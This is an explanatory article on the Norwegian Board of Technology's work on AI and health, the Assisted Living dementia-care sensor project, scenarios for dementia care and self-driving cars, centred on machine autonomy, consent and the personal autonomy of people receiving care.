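Both men are partly right about the figures. The ranking the Board reported still holds, so Frisch overstated his case, but a narrow gap supports a much weaker conclusion than a wide one. The report would have been better if the Board had waited two weeks.

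The wider charge, that the Board stands in the way of new industry, fits the 2018 report badly. Frisch doesn't mention that report, in which the Board called for a national plan. In the article that followed, the Board complained that the government gave AI too little priority. Frisch's other two examples also count against the charge. He criticised the Board for writing in 2021 that Norway was well placed to build a substantial hydrogen industry, and in 2022 that batteries were among Norway's most promising green opportunities. If the Board was wrong, it erred in favour of new industry. Those two examples might support a different complaint, that the Board is too easily impressed by new technology, but AI would be a poor example of that.

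Wanting more AI is in fairly mild tension with questioning the data centres that run it, because a data centre in Norway may serve customers anywhere, and Norwegian hospitals can use AI that runs abroad. The Board's expert group listed strategic capacity and digital sovereignty as possible benefits of data centres, so a centre that gave Norway computing power it controlled would score well. The group plans to propose a way of ranking projects before the end of 2026.

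## What did the work say about autonomous machines and the independence of people in care?

Lovett and her colleagues mostly saw autonomous machines as a way to help people manage on their own for longer, but they also worried about privacy, consent and who would answer for a machine's decisions. Machine autonomy is a system's capacity to decide and act without a person directing each step. More of it can increase or reduce personal autonomy, which is a person's capacity to run their own life.

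In a reminder system from Assisted Living, a research project Lovett took part in, a resident on the way out could press a button by the front door, and a loudspeaker would announce whether a window was open or an appliance was still on. The researchers planned for the system to learn to run this check without the button, which would make the machine more autonomous. Someone who forgets to turn off the stove will probably forget to press the button too, so the automatic check could make living at home much safer for them. A resident with a good memory might find it a nuisance. If the system called the staff instead of speaking to the resident, the resident would lose the choice of who finds out that the stove was left on.

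### Lovett's 2019 talk on health technology

Lovett was interested in self-care before AI became her main subject. In the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Can the mobile phone serve to improve public health service*, an article on an earlier project, she described how cheap sensors and apps let people check their own moles for melanoma or monitor their diabetes.

In her September 2019 talk on mobile health and AI, Lovett presented five opportunities and paired each with a problem:

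| Opportunity | How AI could help | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing disease | Earlier diagnosis and finding people at risk | Biased algorithms |
| Better treatment | Treatment tailored to the person | Black boxes |
| Engaging patients | People monitor and manage their own illness | Trust in sharing sensitive data |
| Better use of resources | More efficient work and faster treatment | Systems that win at any price, and whether they serve the patient or society |
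| Research and innovation | New treatments and medicines | A regulatory grey area, because the product keeps changing |

The regulatory problem comes from machines that improve with use. If a regulator approves a device in March and it then learns from thousands of patients, doctors will be using an unapproved version by September.

Engaging patients is the opportunity that most directly concerns personal autonomy, and it depends on people's willingness to share their data. Lovett's cautionary example was Streams, an app for clinicians that DeepMind developed with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). By her account, the arrangement covered 1.6 million patient records, and nobody had consulted the patients or asked for their consent. After criticism, DeepMind set up an independent ethics panel, consulted user panels, promised the NHS five years of free use and kept the data in the UK.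 The Streams team then moved to Google. Lovett probably meant that patients shouldn't have to rely on safeguards that a company adopts voluntarily and can later change.

She proposed a "digital social contract". She thought Norway had two competitive advantages, data and trust, and wanted citizens to have real control over their data and a right to an explanation. She also wanted to require developers to build ethics into the systems, but left open whether algorithms should be public or auditors should check them. In her slide, she called for AI in every master's degree, going further on education than she did in the Board's article on skills.

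These rights work best for people who can use them. Someone with dementia may struggle to follow an explanation or keep track of who has their data.

### The Assisted Living project

The Assisted Living project tried to develop technology with people in this position. Thorstensen, Casagrande and colleagues (2020), in *Assisted Living-prosjektet*, describe its aim as helping people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia to live dignified lives in their own homes. OsloMet led the project from 2016 to 2020, with funding from the Research Council of Norway. It was also an experiment in "responsible research and innovation", in which researchers involve the people a technology will affect and consider its consequences while they can still change it.

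Lovett is the seventh of the publication's 17 authors. The project had two members from the Board, Lovett and Adele Flakke Johannessen. The publication credits no specific part of the work to Lovett, but it credits the Board with leading the "dialogue cafés" with older people and organising a scenario exercise on dementia care. Researchers in engineering and health ran the sensor trial.

The cafés took place in a sheltered housing complex. Researchers first visited two or three times a week to get to know the residents. At each café, three to six people sat at a table with a moderator and a note-taker, and stories about two invented characters, Helmer (85) and Nora (77), started the discussion. The residents enjoyed the cafés and felt that the researchers listened to them. Some were surprised that anyone wanted their views, because they had expected only to receive information.

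The residents had much less influence on the technology. The project was committed to machine learning from the start, so it could have done little if, for example, their greatest need had been for more company. Thorstensen and colleagues acknowledge that the residents had limited opportunities to contribute to working products or benefit from them.

Students also interviewed older people about the technology in their homes, and researchers held five focus groups with health workers. The older people tended to see technology as more useful for others, or for themselves later, than for themselves now. Some worried about privacy and about machines replacing care from staff.

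The reminder system never worked in the housing complex. Its parts communicated in the laboratory, but the complex had thick brick walls and more than 60 Wi-Fi networks, and the researchers couldn't connect the loudspeaker to the same network as the other devices. They therefore couldn't test the system's effect on health or quality of life, and the project provides no evidence that the door check made anyone more independent.

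The sensors could still collect data, so the researchers equipped eight flats with motion, power and magnetic sensors. They used machine learning to predict which sensor would react next, and achieved at best 83 per cent accuracy with all 15 sensors. A model trained in other flats reached about 80 per cent in a new one almost immediately, so a new resident would not have to wait long for the system to learn.

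At 83 per cent accuracy, roughly one prediction in six was wrong. Predicting that somebody will walk from the bedroom to the bathroom is also different from recognising that they are in trouble. The researchers thought 15 sensors could be enough to warn of something unusual, such as a day without eating, but that more advanced help would need many more. They also used low-resolution video to distinguish between four activities, including sitting and standing, with 86 per cent accuracy. They considered this a minimal intrusion into private life, though some residents might reasonably object to any camera in their home.

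Thorstensen and colleagues also compared the project with a British and a German one. They found that explaining a technology seemed to ease some doubts about its usefulness but didn't remove the ethical problems. A system can work as intended and still conflict with how someone wants to live, and they thought this especially true of systems that predict behaviour and raise alarms. They argued this more than they measured it, but the argument is good, since a resident who likes to walk around at night has a reason to object to even an accurate alarm.

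The project's preliminary study recommended asking for consent repeatedly instead of once. This makes sense for people whose memory is failing, since they may forget about sensors they agreed to months earlier. Relatives can help, but they can also influence the answer. The regional ethics committee decided that the study was outside its remit, so the Norwegian Centre for Research Data and OsloMet's data protection officer reviewed and approved it.

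### Three scenarios for dementia care

At the end of the project, the Board considered what kind of care such technology might serve. About 80,000 Norwegians had a dementia diagnosis, and the number was likely to double by 2040, according to the Board's *Dementia care in 2035*. The Board wrote three scenarios organised around two questions: how to divide the work of care, and whether to put control over the disease or personal autonomy first.

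In "Omsorgsdugnad" (roughly, care as a communal effort), relatives, neighbours, charities and school pupils provide most of the help. The municipality coordinates them, and technology tracks the disease. "På egne premisser" ("On one's own terms") starts from the wishes of people with dementia, who help decide how to use the technology. Volunteers earn credit in a municipal time bank. In "Trygge rammer" ("Safe surroundings"), the state invests in early diagnosis and prevention, and municipalities use new technology to collect data and follow up with people regularly.

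The same sensor could appear in all three. In "På egne premisser" the person with dementia would have a say in what it reports, while in "Trygge rammer" it would mainly supply data to the municipality.

People from the voluntary sector, public care services, research and business discussed the scenarios at a four-hour workshop and proposed reliable internet access for everyone, a welfare technology ombud in every municipality and a campaign for GPS, which can let someone with dementia go out alone but also lets others track them. They also suggested that everyone write an "age plan" describing the old age they want. This is perhaps the best idea for protecting personal autonomy, because people would record their wishes while they could still explain them. But they may change their minds later, and it isn't obvious which wishes should count. Neither account of the workshop lists people with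 dementia among the participants, though interest organisations may have spoken for them.

Lovett isn't credited with the scenario report. Thorstensen and colleagues attribute it to the Board and Johannessen, and the Board's web page names no author.

### Self-driving cars and responsibility

Self-driving cars involve much the same trade-offs, with more risk to bystanders. The Norwegian Board of Technology's report *Self-Driving Cars*, which has no named author on its web page, covers the technology, when it was likely to arrive and the infrastructure it would need. The Board expected better traffic flow and safer roads, and identified safety, responsibility and privacy as the main challenges.

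The Norwegian Board of Technology's earlier article *Driverless cars*, which seems to date from 2016, explains these challenges in more detail. Human error causes about 90 per cent of car accidents, so removing the driver could save many lives. The transition may be the dangerous period, because the car drives itself only some of the time and the person behind the wheel isn't sure who is in control. A night nurse could similarly assume that a fall sensor is monitoring a patient when it isn't. Hackers had also taken control of a Jeep through its entertainment system.

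The Board pointed out that Norwegian law required a driver to be in full control of the car at all times. It asked whether the law should recognise a computer as the driver, and who would then be liable for an accident. It also warned that companies and authorities would be able to track people's movements more closely.

Driverless cars could give older and blind people the independence to travel alone. But the greatest benefits would come if every car on the road were digitally coordinated, and people would then lose the freedom to drive themselves.

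In the ethics chapter of its 2020 AI strategy, the Norwegian Government wrote that machine autonomy raises questions about who is responsible for the consequences of a system's decisions and how to limit such autonomy, but it didn't answer either question there. The principles that follow are more helpful, and include a person's right not to be subject to automated processing when the decision significantly affects them, human involvement at every stage, and systems that others can audit. They still don't settle whether the manufacturer, the municipality or the nurse is to blame when an alarm fails to go off.

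The Board returned to transport in *Digital skifte for transport* (2020). Joakim Valevatn led the study, which covered 16 technologies and called for a long-term plan for self-driving vehicles, including rules on their use, privacy and safety. A separate proposal for a national strategy, *Forslag til nasjonal strategi for automatisert veitransport*, also argued that it was time for Norway to decide how to handle the technology. Progress on the roads has been cautious. In January 2026, Kollektivtrafikkforeningen's *Mobilitet til lunsj* (2026) described a pilot service in Groruddalen and Lørenskog with five self-driving vehicles, each with a safety operator.

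### Later work on AI in health

Anne Siri K. Bekkelund managed the Norwegian Board of Technology's next major project on AI in health, which the Board described as a continuation of its work on mobile health and AI. There was also some continuity in the people, as four of the five experts, Nassehi, Fosse, Madsen and Riegler, share surnames with Lovett's co-authors on the 2018 report.

The resulting report, the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in the clinic*, identifies six trends. Patients would first contact the health service through a digital system, and staff would have digital assistants. Patients would be diagnosed and treated in one visit, people would monitor their own health, equipment would keep improving itself, and prevention would become more personal. Self-improving equipment causes the regulatory problem Lovett had raised in 2019, but the Board's summary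 mainly describes the equipment's benefits.

Home monitoring had meanwhile moved into ordinary care, and ten per cent of Norwegian municipalities used it during the coronavirus pandemic. In Larvik, patients at high risk had digital thermometers and devices that measured the oxygen in their blood, and the system automatically contacted health workers if a reading looked serious. The Assisted Living researchers had hoped to get closer to this kind of automatic call for help. The task in Larvik was easier, because a dangerous oxygen level is much simpler to define than a dangerous situation in someone's kitchen.

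The Directorate of Health has since taken on the practical work. Tidende's *Ny plan for trygg og effektiv bruk av KI i helse- og omsorgssektoren* (2024), an article in a dental journal, reports that the assistant health director, Mariann Hornnes, launched a joint AI plan for the sector on 13 August 2024. The health ministry had commissioned the plan, and many organisations contributed. As Lovett presented it, the 2026–2027 version aims for care of equal or better quality, safe systems that are used safely, and more time for health workers. It also aims to help people look after their own health and that of their families, a kind of self-care she had promoted at the Board.

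Lovett's documented roles at the Directorate are managing the frameworks project and presenting the Directorate's work, which do not establish that she wrote the joint plan. Helsedirektoratet's programme for the October 2024 meeting on quality assurance listed her to introduce the background to a report, followed by her colleague Maja Gran Erke presenting the report itself. Helsedirektoratet's *Informasjons- og innspillsmøte om offentlig KI-tjeneste* (2025) lists her first among seven presenters of the planned public AI service for health advice.

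The case for the public service is partly about personal autonomy. In *Er kunstig intelligens gunstig intelligens*, Sveinung Tornås, who heads the Directorate's innovation department, said people like international AI assistants because they are anonymous, easy to use and always available. Tornås warned that users have little chance of judging the quality of the answers. A service with checked sources could help them make better decisions, provided they trust the state with questions they now ask anonymously. The Directorate's November 2025 outline includes individual health data, human oversight and control, and "agentic AI", meaning systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.
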